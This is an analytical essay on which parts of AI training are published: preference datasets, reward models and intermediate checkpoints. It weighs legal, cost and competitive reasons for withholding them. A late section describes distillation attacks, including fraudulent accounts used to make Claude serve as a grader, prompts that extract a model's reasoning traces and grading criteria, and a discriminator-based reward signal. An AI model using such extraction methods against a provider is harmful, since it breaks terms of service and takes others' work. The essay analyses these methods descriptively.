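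Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is larger and more varied, covering general questions, science, 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages besides English. The answers come from 17 models, so the data doesn't follow any one assistant through its training. Annotators had instructions to skip requests for unsafe content, medical or legal advice, and information about the assistant itself, so researchers can learn almost nothing from the dataset about when people want an assistant to refuse, although they can learn a lot about how people judge code.

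Even the published guidelines may not cover all the training annotators received. NVIDIA used Scale AI for most of HelpSteer3-Preference and a company named Translated for the multilingual part. Scale AI's annotators tended to give firm verdicts, while Translated's more often called an answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be decisive, although the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the answers differ less.

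Lambert's claim is right if it means a modern assistant released with all the human comparisons used to train it. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super does not meet that standard either, because its published reward model was trained partly on recent human preferences that are not in the named datasets. OpenAssistant is an exception to a literal "none", however, so "very few" is safer.

The older datasets are also much less useful for training. In the original HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B separately on three datasets and measured each resulting model's accuracy on RewardBench. Accuracy was 73.9% with Anthropic's data, 79.1% with OpenAssistant's and 88.8% with HelpSteer2's ratings, although HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs of answers.

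### Llama 2's unpublished comparisons

Meta described its preference data for Llama 2 in unusual detail but released none of it. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, chose one, and rated how strongly they preferred it on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". The average comparison had 3.9 turns of conversation and about 800 tokens. Meta collected helpfulness and safety judgements separately, under different guidelines, and trained a reward model for each. It left out every safety comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

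This gave Meta 1,418,091 comparisons. Lambert first estimated in his newsletter that they cost $20 million or more, then lowered the figure to about $8 million in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* because he had not accounted for the several turns in each conversation. This outsider's estimate works out to less than $6 per comparison. In his earlier post, Interconnects' *Llama 2*, he reported no sign that Meta would release either the dataset or a reward model.

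Meta also used about 1.5 million public comparisons. It included all of Anthropic's harmlessness data when training the safety reward model, so Anthropic's release helped shape Llama 2. But nobody outside Meta can inspect the comparisons that Meta bought.

Meta's own tests suggest that the public data was a poor substitute for Meta's. OpenAssistant's reward model correctly predicted 53.8% of the choices in Meta's helpfulness test set, where guessing would get 50%. Meta's helpfulness model predicted 63.2% overall, and 80.7% where the annotator had called one answer significantly better. Meta's model had the advantage of training on the same kind of comparisons as the test, which outsiders can't get.

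| Dataset | Judgements | Who made them | Whose answers they judged | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless (2022) | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Anthropic's models | MIT |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Rankings within more than 10,000 complete conversation trees | Volunteers, from a pool of over 13,500 | Other volunteers' | Apache 2.0 |
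| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | 1,418,091 comparisons | Paid annotators | Versions of Llama 2's chat model | Not released |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 7,118 pairs after filtering | Scale AI annotators, 3 to 5 per pair | Mostly NVIDIA's models | CC BY 4.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions | 17 models from several developers | CC BY 4.0 |

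### Why the instructions matter as much as the labels

For InstructGPT, OpenAI published labelling instructions but withheld the comparisons, the opposite of what Anthropic did. According to Lambert's slides, OpenAI later deleted the main document, and he recovered and now hosts a copy. He adds that people outside a lab normally never see such instructions.

A label records which answer an annotator chose, but the annotator may have been following a rule in the instructions. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, for example, an annotator should slightly prefer the shorter of two answers that seem equally good. A researcher who had only the labels would find a mild preference for brevity and could easily mistake it for a fact about people. When the question is who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that names the right winner but gets the date and city wrong should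 beat one that gets only the winner wrong. For code, annotators had to check whether the answer contained enough comments.

Instructions can also affect how consistently annotators label answers. Early in the HelpSteer2 project, agreement between annotators on helpfulness was 0.465 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. NVIDIA and Scale AI then clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as a prompt with unclear instructions, used more annotators per answer, and removed unreliable annotators. Agreement rose to 0.706, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from the clarifications.

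In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic largely let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic's labels probably reflect the workers' own tastes more than NVIDIA's do, which matters to anyone combining the two datasets.

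Published instructions can't capture everything that annotators learned. Ouyang and colleagues also trained InstructGPT's labelers during onboarding and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, a researcher with both the instructions and the comparisons could measure how closely the annotators followed the rules, and then check whether the assistant followed them. Lambert notes that the link between the data and an assistant's behaviour remains largely unaudited.

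### Legal reasons for withholding

**Vendor contracts.** Lambert reports that vendors' default terms often prohibit customers from publishing the data they buy, sometimes in the fine print. He quotes no contract, so it is hard to say how common or strict these clauses are. They are evidently negotiable, since NVIDIA bought comparisons through Scale AI and published them under a licence that allows commercial use. A default clause may well stop a team that thinks of publishing only after signing, but it is a weaker excuse for a developer that spends millions and could ask for different terms at the start.

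Some preference data comes from ordinary users. OpenAI, for instance, sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better. Their conversations can contain names, illnesses or an employer's secrets. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a lawful basis for publishing personal data, and users do not consent to publication merely by choosing an answer.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by planning for publication. OpenAssistant told its volunteers that their contributions would be public. NVIDIA took most of its HelpSteer2 prompts from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users chose to share conversations, and told annotators to skip prompts containing personal details. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts, so its users' privacy is unlikely to explain why Meta has kept the Llama 2 comparisons private.

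Preference data can contain copyrighted text, because a user may paste in a newspaper article or a model may reproduce a song. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines dealt with this by excluding requests for lyrics, film scripts and passages from books. Blankvoort (2026) warns in *Assessing data transparency* that many openly licensed datasets still contain copyrighted material. Releasing a reward model instead of its data doesn't entirely remove the privacy and copyright risks, because people can sometimes recover training text from a model's weights.

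Liesenfeld and Dingemanse surveyed more than 45 AI systems in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) and argue that many providers withhold information about training and fine-tuning data to evade scientific, legal and regulatory scrutiny. They accept that publishing data can expose a developer to legal claims. But if the developer has already copied protected work, secrecy only makes the copying harder to discover. A survey of what companies disclose can't establish their motives, so the claim that they are evading scrutiny is plausible but unproven.

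Several AI companies' terms of service forbid customers to use model outputs to develop competing models. ShareGPT's conversations include ChatGPT's replies, so NVIDIA deleted those replies before using the users' prompts in HelpSteer2. It then trained a 22-billion-parameter model to write new replies that fit what the user wrote next. In one example, the user asks how to calm an acquaintance who is about to resign and then asks for a joke about resigning. The new reply suggests trying humour, which makes the request for a joke a natural follow-up.

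NVIDIA signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral to use and release answers from two Mistral models in HelpSteer3-Preference. Developers can get permission this way, but each agreement requires time and bargaining power that a university group may not have.

These legal limits do little to explain why Meta didn't publish the Llama 2 preference data. Meta's own models wrote the answers and paid workers wrote the prompts, so a vendor's contract is the most likely legal obstacle. Meta might also have had commercial reasons to keep the data private.

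### Replacing people with a language model

Open projects can avoid most of these obstacles by having a language model judge answers. For UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset that Ai2 used to train reward models for Tülu 2.5, GPT-4 rated several models' answers to each prompt. A program can then pair the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a larger dataset, OpenHermesPreferences, with about a million AI-generated preferences.

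Using a language model as the judge costs less than hiring annotators and needs no vendor. The judge's prompt contains the written instructions, so a project can publish them in full. Developers can also run the judge again on answers from each new checkpoint, which keeps the data up to date. Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4's terms of service may restrict commercial use of datasets it has judged. An open-weight judge with a permissive licence would remove that restriction.

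The first loss is in accuracy. HelpSteer3-Preference cites a RewardBench score of 86.0% for GPT-4 as a judge, compared with 94.1% for NVIDIA's reward model from HelpSteer2-Preference. GPT-4 also tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. Another loss comes from position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears. NVIDIA's human annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a gap of about 5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues compare this with earlier research that measured position bias of between 25% and 75% in GPT-4 and Claude as judges. The models tested are now old, and today's judges may well do better.

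Even a better AI judge would not provide a record of what people prefer. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on human comparisons that it has never published. When an open project trains on GPT-4's judgments, some of the preferences in those comparisons pass into its model. Although the judgments are public, nobody outside OpenAI can trace them to the annotators and instructions that shaped them.

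## Which intermediate checkpoints have been published

Researchers can study how a model changed during a training stage by giving the same prompts to checkpoints from before, during and after it. They could not learn this from preference data alone, even if the data were complete. Outsiders can download thousands of checkpoints, but almost all of them come from pretraining. For preference tuning, developers usually publish at most one checkpoint, from the end of the stage, and the companies behind the most popular open-weight models rarely publish even that.

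### Three kinds of checkpoint

A developer who announces "checkpoints" may mean the base model, stage checkpoints saved at the end of later training stages, or within-run checkpoints saved partway through a stage. If an assistant flatters its users, a researcher could use stage checkpoints to find out that the flattery appeared during DPO. The researcher would need within-run checkpoints from DPO to learn whether it appeared in the first hundred updates or built up slowly.

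Ai2 trains the base models of its Olmo 3 family in three stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains that Ai2 deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the second stage, called midtraining. If a base model can follow an instruction, it may have learned to do so from this material rather than from ordinary web text.

A base model may also be made by merging several checkpoints, which means combining their weights into one set, rather than taken from a single run. According to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B*, the engineers ran midtraining twice and merged the results. They then trained on long documents and merged four more checkpoints to get the final file. The 7-billion-parameter version was not merged, so it is easier to trace.

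### What else a checkpoint needs

A researcher can test or fine-tune a checkpoint with only its weights. Other research requires the order of the training data, the state of the optimiser and the training logs.

Researchers can use the order of the training data to trace a change in a model to the text that may have caused it. *Pythia* (2023) describes a family of models from the nonprofit EleutherAI that were all trained on the same data in the same order, so that researchers can identify exactly which data the model had been trained on by each checkpoint. Each Pythia training step covers 2,097,152 tokens. If a model can reproduce a passage at step 51,000 but couldn't at step 50,000, the researcher has about 2.1 billion tokens to search instead of the full 300 billion. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model generates its own training text during training. A researcher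 would need the generated answers and their scores as well as the prompts.

The optimiser state lets someone continue a run as the developer would have. Many developers train with AdamW, an algorithm that keeps two running averages for every weight: $m$, the average of recent gradients, and $v$, the average of their squares. Leaving out some corrections, each update to a weight $\theta$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

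where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Anyone who resumes from the weights alone must start both averages again from zero, so the first updates will differ from those of the original run. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an outside team that avoided this problem with OLMo 2 1B. The team wanted to repeat midtraining with some documents of its own added, and it downloaded the weights from step 1,907,359 together with their AdamW state.

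Training logs contain measurements such as the loss at each step, which help researchers decide which checkpoints to open. Even well-documented projects have gaps in their public logs. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) found no public loss logs for the two smallest Pythia models, and had to combine three partial logs for the 1-billion-parameter model because its run had restarted.

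### The pretraining record

Pythia set the pattern for later releases. Its models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and each has 154 checkpoints. One is the untrained network at step 0, ten come from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 come from every 1,000th step until the end of training. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine more runs, with different random seeds, for each of five sizes. These 45 runs have 154 checkpoints each, or 6,930 in total. EleutherAI built Pythia to study pretraining, so it contains no preference-tuned assistants.

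*LLM360* (2023), from an initiative of the same name, introduced two 7-billion-parameter models, Amber and CrystalCoder, and released their optimiser states and data sequence as well as their intermediate checkpoints. The initiative later introduced a 65-billion-parameter model in *LLM360 K2* (2025).

Ai2 has published intermediate checkpoints for the longest series of models. With the first *OLMo* (2024), at 1 and 7 billion parameters, it released more than 500 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart, along with the training logs and tools for reconstructing the data order. Checkpoints from the main run of OLMo 2 1B are sparser, mostly 10,000 steps apart. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found only six from the first 30,000 steps, so they added checkpoints from a separate Ai2 release, which starts from the same initial weights and has a checkpoint every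 1,000 steps up to step 36,000.

Olmo 3 probably has the largest set of published checkpoints for a single model. The first pretraining stage of the 7B version ran for 1,413,814 steps. The published checkpoints include steps 1,411,000, 1,412,000 and 1,413,000, so this stage alone has about 1,400 if Ai2 published one every 1,000 steps throughout. For the 32B version, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists checkpoints from step 0 to step 656,000, the end of the first stage.

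A developer can publish many checkpoints and still leave out the period researchers want to study. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that Pythia models begin to learn word forms, such as plurals and verb endings, within about the first 100 million tokens. This takes fewer than 50 training steps, but Pythia's doubling schedule provides several checkpoints from that period. The earliest trained checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B that they used was from step 1,000, after about 4.2 billion tokens. They regret that Ai2 released no checkpoints from around the time this learning begins.

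### From base model to assistant: Olmo 3 7B Instruct

Ai2 makes two main kinds of Olmo 3 assistant. The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Ai2 published five models on the path to the 7B Instruct model.

| Published model | Training that produced it |
|---|---|
| Olmo-3-1025-7B (base model) | About 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of midtraining and 50 billion for handling long documents |
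| Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT | SFT on examples with written-out reasoning |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | SFT on about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning, including some that call software functions |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO | DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct (final assistant) | Reinforcement learning, largely on answers that a program can check |

The second row is easy to miss because Ai2's own summary of the lineage goes straight from the base model to Instruct-SFT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) points out that Instruct-SFT started from the Think-SFT weights. A researcher who compared only the base model with Instruct-SFT would therefore attribute the combined effects of two rounds of training to one. Researchers can avoid this mistake because Ai2 published the Think-SFT checkpoint.

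The checkpoints saved during pretraining are in the same online repository as the base model. Their names give the stage and step, such as "stage1-step10000". The midtraining checkpoints go up to about step 47,600, and the checkpoints for long documents go up to step 11,921.

### The thinner record after pretraining

OLMo 2 has the clearest counts of published checkpoints from the later stages of training. For the 1B model, Yahia and colleagues list one SFT checkpoint, one DPO checkpoint, and at least 12 checkpoints from the first round of reinforcement learning, spaced 200 steps apart. For the 7B model, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used all six checkpoints released from the final reinforcement learning run, from step 60 to step 360.

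Six checkpoints are few compared with the hundreds from pretraining, but the run was short, and one every 60 steps is enough to follow a trend. The larger gap is in SFT and DPO, where Ai2's original model has only one public file per stage. Anyone who wants to study how preference tuning changes this model has to run the tuning again. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* also rebuilt the later stages of OLMo 2 1B from Ai2's data, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in an SFT run of 13,466 updates and every 500 in a DPO run of 2,905.

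Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's Olmo 3 models, announced in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that all of them come with intermediate checkpoints and training logs. The release includes checkpoints from reinforcement learning, and Ai2's page *Olmo 3 7B Think* gives one from step 1,375 as an example. Ai2's *Olmo 3 post training*, a collection of the family's later-stage files, also lists intermediate checkpoints for the RL-Zero models, which go directly from the base model to reinforcement learning in a single field such as mathematics or code.

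The coverage is uneven, however. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used five checkpoints from the 2,400 steps of the RL-Zero code model. For a later and larger assistant, described in *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct*, Ai2 released only "the final few checkpoints" of reinforcement learning, citing "a checkpointing issue". Ai2 also advertises step-by-step checkpoints on the card for the SFT version of the same model, but the wording and the example step are identical to those on the 7B Think card, so the text may be a template.

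Outsiders have started to recreate checkpoints that developers did not publish. One group, which studies how models start to say that they are being tested, re-ran the first 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for Olmo 3 32B Think. It published checkpoints from steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 as cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*. The group could do this only because Ai2 had released the base model, the training code and the data in its original order.

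### Other releases with stage checkpoints

Developers publish checkpoints from the end of a training stage more often than checkpoints from partway through the later stages. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled ten model lineages in which every stage after pretraining is public. Nine are from Ai2, of which seven are OLMo 2, Olmo 3 or Tülu 3 models and two are Tülu 2 models. The tenth is Zephyr, an assistant from Hugging Face.

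The public checkpoints of Tülu 3 begin at SFT because Ai2 built on Llama 3.1, which Meta had pretrained. Meta also requires users to request access to its base models, so for the Tülu models, Kou and colleagues started their comparison at the SFT checkpoint.

SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face with a public base model. Kou and colleagues measured the effect of its preference-tuning stage, which requires versions of the model from before and after that stage.

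NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade splits reinforcement learning into separate stages, including ones for human feedback, mathematics and code. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, compare three public checkpoints in the 8B version's lineage: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, NVIDIA's SFT model and the model after the human-feedback stage. With the last two, a researcher can measure what training on human feedback changed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports 500 steps for the mathematics stage alone, during which the engineers raised the maximum answer length from 24,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 40,000. A researcher who has only the checkpoint from the end of that stage can't separate the effects of the three phases.

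Apertus 1.5, which a group of Swiss public institutions released in October 2026, is the best recent case for studying preference tuning. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) lists a base model, an SFT model and a reinforcement learning model at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. DPO was then applied to produce the 70B assistant. The 8B model has a separate DPO checkpoint, followed by a final stage that trains it to follow the project's published charter of values. The project also released its preference pairs, so outsiders have the 8B model from before and after DPO, as well as the data. The repositories of the two final models include major checkpoints from within training runs. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading anything, but the licence is otherwise permissive.

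Reinforcement learning comes before DPO in Apertus's training and after it in Olmo 3's. Because both families are public, researchers can begin to test whether this order changes the effects of preference tuning, although the two projects also differ in data and much else.

| Release | Sizes | Checkpoints from inside pretraining | Checkpoints from later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 14M to 12B | 154 per model | None; base models only |
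| OLMo (2024) | 1B and 7B | More than 500, every 1,000 steps | Outside the pretraining release |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 8B, 70B and 405B | None; built on Llama 3.1 | SFT, DPO and final |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1B to 32B | Mostly every 10,000 steps for 1B | SFT, DPO and final; within-run copies of reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7B and 32B | Probably about 1,400 for the first stage of 7B | SFT, DPO and final; within-run copies of reinforcement learning, with gaps |
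| Nemotron-Cascade (2025) | 8B | None; built on Qwen3 | SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | 8B and 70B | Major ones only | SFT, reinforcement learning and final; also DPO for 8B |

### What the most used open-weight families release

The models most people download to build products are not in that table. For the popular open-weight families, developers often release a base model and a finished assistant but nothing in between. *BODHI* (2026), a study of how training affects the variety of models' reasoning, reports that popular vendors do not release intermediate checkpoints from after pretraining. *BODHI* therefore trained most of its checkpoints itself, starting from public base models such as Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and published them. Researchers can use these checkpoints to study general questions about training methods, but not to learn what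 happened in Alibaba's or Google's own runs.

Some smaller and older models are exceptions, including two whose lineages Liu and colleagues studied. DeepSeek, which develops a leading family of open-weight models, published the full set of stages for DeepSeekMath 7B: a base model, a supervised model and a reinforcement learning model. InternLM2 7B, a Chinese model, has a public supervised fine-tuning checkpoint.

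Base models are harder to survey. The European Open Source AI Index, a database of how open different AI models are, names a base model for each family where its contributors could identify one. Its August 2026 edition lists the base model as "unspecified" for Kimi K2.5, gpt-oss and Qwen. That label is weak evidence that a developer withheld its base model, since Alibaba has published base models for several sizes of Qwen.

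| Family | Base model | Stage checkpoints between base and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Public for some sizes, including Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B; not released for Qwen3 32B | None known |
| DeepSeek | Public for V3 and V3.1, the bases of R1 and V3.2 | DeepSeekMath 7B only |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | Unspecified for K2.5 | None known |
| GLM (Zhipu) | Unclear; the index gives only the name GLM-5, which is also the name of the assistant | None known |
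| Llama (Meta) | Public for Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick | None known |
| Muse (Meta) | Unclear; the index has no entry for Muse Spark Open | None known |
| Gemma (Google) | Public for Gemma 3 12B and 27B | None known |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Unspecified | None known |

Qwen3 32B is the clearest case of a missing base model. Ettinger and colleagues, who compare their own 32B Think model with it, note that Alibaba has released no base model at that size but do not explain why. Alibaba did release the 8B base model from the same generation, so it evidently decides size by size and does not object to publishing base models in general. It may have withheld the 32B base model for commercial reasons or because a base model, which has had no safety training, could be misused.

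### Whether cost explains the gaps

Storage is the most obvious cost of publishing checkpoints. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 64 gigabytes, so a hundred such checkpoints need 6.4 terabytes.

Including the optimiser state makes each checkpoint file several times larger. AdamW's two running averages usually take four bytes each per parameter, and training software usually stores the weights at four bytes too, for a total of 12 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model then takes 384 gigabytes, and a hundred take 38.4 terabytes. The table shows the monthly storage cost at an assumed $25 per terabyte, and includes a trillion-parameter model for comparison.

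| 100 checkpoints of | Storage | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 32B model, weights only | 6.4 TB | $1,920 |
| 32B model, ready to resume training | 38.4 TB | $11,520 |
| 1,000B model, weights only | 200 TB | $60,000 |
| 1,000B model, ready to resume training | 1,200 TB | $360,000 |

Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training Olmo 3 Think 32B at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. Storing a hundred resumable checkpoints for a year would add about 0.4%, or about 4% if the real price of storage were ten times higher. Serving downloads costs extra, but a developer could limit this cost by publishing ten well-chosen checkpoints instead of a hundred.

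The staff time needed to name, test and document every file is harder to estimate, and the open projects' mistakes suggest that it is not trivial. A faulty checkpoint can mislead researchers more than a missing one. Yahia and colleagues found that the released base model of OLMo 2 1B does not match the last checkpoint of the midtraining run that Ai2 names as its source, which may explain why some scores jump at the start of the later stages. They also excluded three early checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B from some comparisons because these performed like an untrained network, although the checkpoints around them worked normally. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* reports a defect in the checkpoints of Pythia 1B as well.

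Developers also have to keep the files. Engineers often delete old checkpoints during a run to save space, and they repeat the later stages many times with different settings. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage after pretraining several times to find good learning rates. A developer that didn't plan for publication may have no tidy series of checkpoints left, and even one that did plan can lose most of a series, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3.1.

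These costs could explain why a university group publishes ten within-run checkpoints instead of a thousand, but not why a large company publishes no stage checkpoints. A company that trains in stages begins each stage from the file saved at the end of the previous one, so it has already stored that file. For a 32B model, three stage checkpoints total 192 gigabytes, which would cost about $5 a month to store at the assumed price. The unpublished base model of Qwen3 32B is a single 64-gigabyte file.

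Outsiders pay far more to replace what a developer doesn't publish. The later training stages of Olmo 3 Think 32B took about nine days, which comes to roughly $440,000 at the same GPU price if the whole cluster was busy. Researchers could repeat those stages because Ai2 published the data and code, but for Qwen3 32B they would have neither the data nor the base model.

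## Competition as a reason for withholding

If developers published more reward models and checkpoints, they would save money for both researchers and competitors. Outsiders often assume that developers keep these files private to avoid helping competitors. Developers have seldom said so, and the explanation fits some files much better than others.

### What a competitor could do with the files

Human judgements are expensive. Lambert put the cost of Meta's Llama 2 comparisons at about $8 million. A reward model captures much of the information in such judgements in a file that anyone can copy. A competitor with the file could get similar scores for as many new answers as it likes without having the comparisons, and would pay only to run the model.

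A competitor with its own SFT model and 100,000 prompts could generate eight answers to each prompt and score all 800,000 with another developer's published reward model. It could then fine-tune on the top answer to each prompt, a method called rejection sampling, or pair the top answer with the bottom one and run DPO. It could also use the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning, or to remove the worst examples from a dataset it already owns. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, lists reward model weights as a separate artefact and notes that other developers can fine-tune them for their own needs or use them for rejection sampling.

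A competitor with the developer's SFT checkpoint could train from it instead of paying for its own demonstrations. With checkpoints from every stage, it could also measure how much each stage contributed. If a coding score rose by 2 points during DPO and by 18 during reinforcement learning, the competitor would know to copy the reinforcement learning stage first. It could also compute DPO's implicit reward from the checkpoints before and after that stage.

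The competitive risk of publishing a checkpoint depends on what the developer has already published. An SFT checkpoint of Claude would be a usable assistant, so publishing it would give away much of what Anthropic sells. Alibaba already lets anyone download the finished Qwen3 32B, which gives competitors a strong starting point. The unpublished base model would also give them more freedom to retrain the model and some clues about Alibaba's methods. Competition is therefore a good explanation for closed companies' secrecy about checkpoints but a weaker one for open-weight developers', unless those developers value their methods more than the models they give away.

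### What companies have stated and what outsiders infer

None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta is known to have publicly given competition as its reason for withholding reward models specifically. Meta did write in its Llama 2 FAQ that "data mixes are intentionally withheld for competitive reasons". A data mix is usually the proportion of each source in the training data, so this statement may not cover the human comparisons, and it doesn't mention the reward models.

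Meta also tried to stop competitors from training on the models it published. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using any part of the models, including their answers, to train another AI model. Meta changed these terms with Llama 3.1. It could have published the Llama 2 reward models under the earlier restriction, although it would have had trouble detecting violations.

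OpenAI's report on GPT-4 weighs "competitive and safety considerations" (quoted by Toloka, a company that supplies training data) against the scientific value of disclosing more. Readers can't tell how much competition and safety each mattered, or whether either was the reason OpenAI didn't release the reward model.

NVIDIA gave a contractual reason for withholding some of the data used to train an early reward model, so an outsider who assumed the reason was competition would have been wrong. The model's page, *NV Llama2 13B RLHF RM*, states that its instruction tuning used about 5,000 proprietary examples that NVIDIA could not release "due to data vendor restrictions".

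Other accounts of the companies' motives are inferences. In *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* (Interconnects, April 2023), Nathan Lambert, then at Hugging Face, offered two guesses about why no company let researchers query its reward models through an interface. The companies might have thought that nobody would use such an interface, or they might have feared that competitors would use it to reproduce their models. He was not sure which was right.

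The guess that few people want reward models looks weaker now. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 of them for a new benchmark, so many people evidently want to build and study them. This doesn't show that developers withhold them to prevent imitation, since a company may never have considered whether to publish.

### Evidence that competitors want another model's judgements

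The best evidence that scoring ability is worth taking is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which alleges that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. Some of these gave Claude answers to grade against rubrics, which in Anthropic's words "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

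If the accusation is right, a leading developer considered Claude's verdicts useful enough to break Anthropic's rules to get them. But Anthropic does not say what share of the 150,000 exchanges involved grading, and they also include reasoning tasks and requests to rewrite politically sensitive answers. All 150,000 make up only about 1% of the total. Anthropic's lists of what the other two developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, sought include coding and the use of software tools but not grading.

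Lambert replied in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that 150,000 samples were "only scratching the surface" and would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He thought a small team at DeepSeek was probably experimenting with rubrics. He considered it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek was grading answers during a live reinforcement learning run, because the access was spread over so many accounts. Rezaei and colleagues needed about a million grading calls for medical prompts alone, which supports his view that 150,000 samples is a small number.

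Lambert also argues that reinforcement learning has made it harder to benefit from another company's model. The policy has to learn from answers it wrote itself, and generating them takes most of the computing power. Copied answers are therefore less useful, but a developer can still use another company's reward model to score its own policy's answers. A good reward model may be one of the few things that a competitor can still borrow.

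*Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a way to steal a strong model's judgements. People ask the model to grade an answer and explain its whole method, including its criteria and how it weighs them. They can then train their own model on these explanations.

The brief also describes a way to obtain a reward signal without asking for any grades. The competitor gives the same prompts to its own model and to the stronger one, then trains a classifier to tell their answers apart. The competitor's model earns reward when the classifier mistakes its answers for the stronger model's. A company that keeps its reward model private can't prevent this as long as it sells access to its assistant. But the classifier measures only how closely an answer resembles the stronger model's, while the original reward model could also identify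 answers better than any the assistant usually gives.

### OpenAI's defences against distillation

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes the company's defences against distillation. The company presents distillation as a safety issue and concentrates on protecting its models' exact reasoning traces, the text that a model writes for itself while it works through a task. It had recently disrupted a campaign to extract these traces. The campaign began by the first week of July, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

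*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises the November results. In an internal test, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also trained smaller models on coding and defensive security tasks. Those that learned from exact reasoning traces did better than those that learned from summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

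These results are about reasoning traces, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. They suggest that a competitor learns more from a detailed record of a model's work than from a brief one. A classic reward model's score contains far less information than a trace, so OpenAI's finding is more relevant to generative reward models, which write out their reasoning. If a company published the weights of one, competitors could generate as much of that reasoning as they could afford, and the company could not stop them by closing their accounts.

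OpenAI's announcement is poor evidence of a purely commercial motive, because OpenAI says it is concerned that distillation spreads abilities that people could use in cyberattacks. Defences against distillation also protect OpenAI's revenue, and outsiders can't tell from the announcement which consideration mattered more.

### Why a reward model may not suit another policy

The commercial argument assumes that a reward model would work for whoever downloaded it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why it might not. Reinforcement learning needs differences between scores. If a policy writes several answers to a prompt and all of them get nearly the same score, training has little to tell it which to prefer. Razin and colleagues measure the differences by the reward variance, which for a prompt $x$ is

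$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. The variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model, because only answers that the policy is likely to write count towards it.

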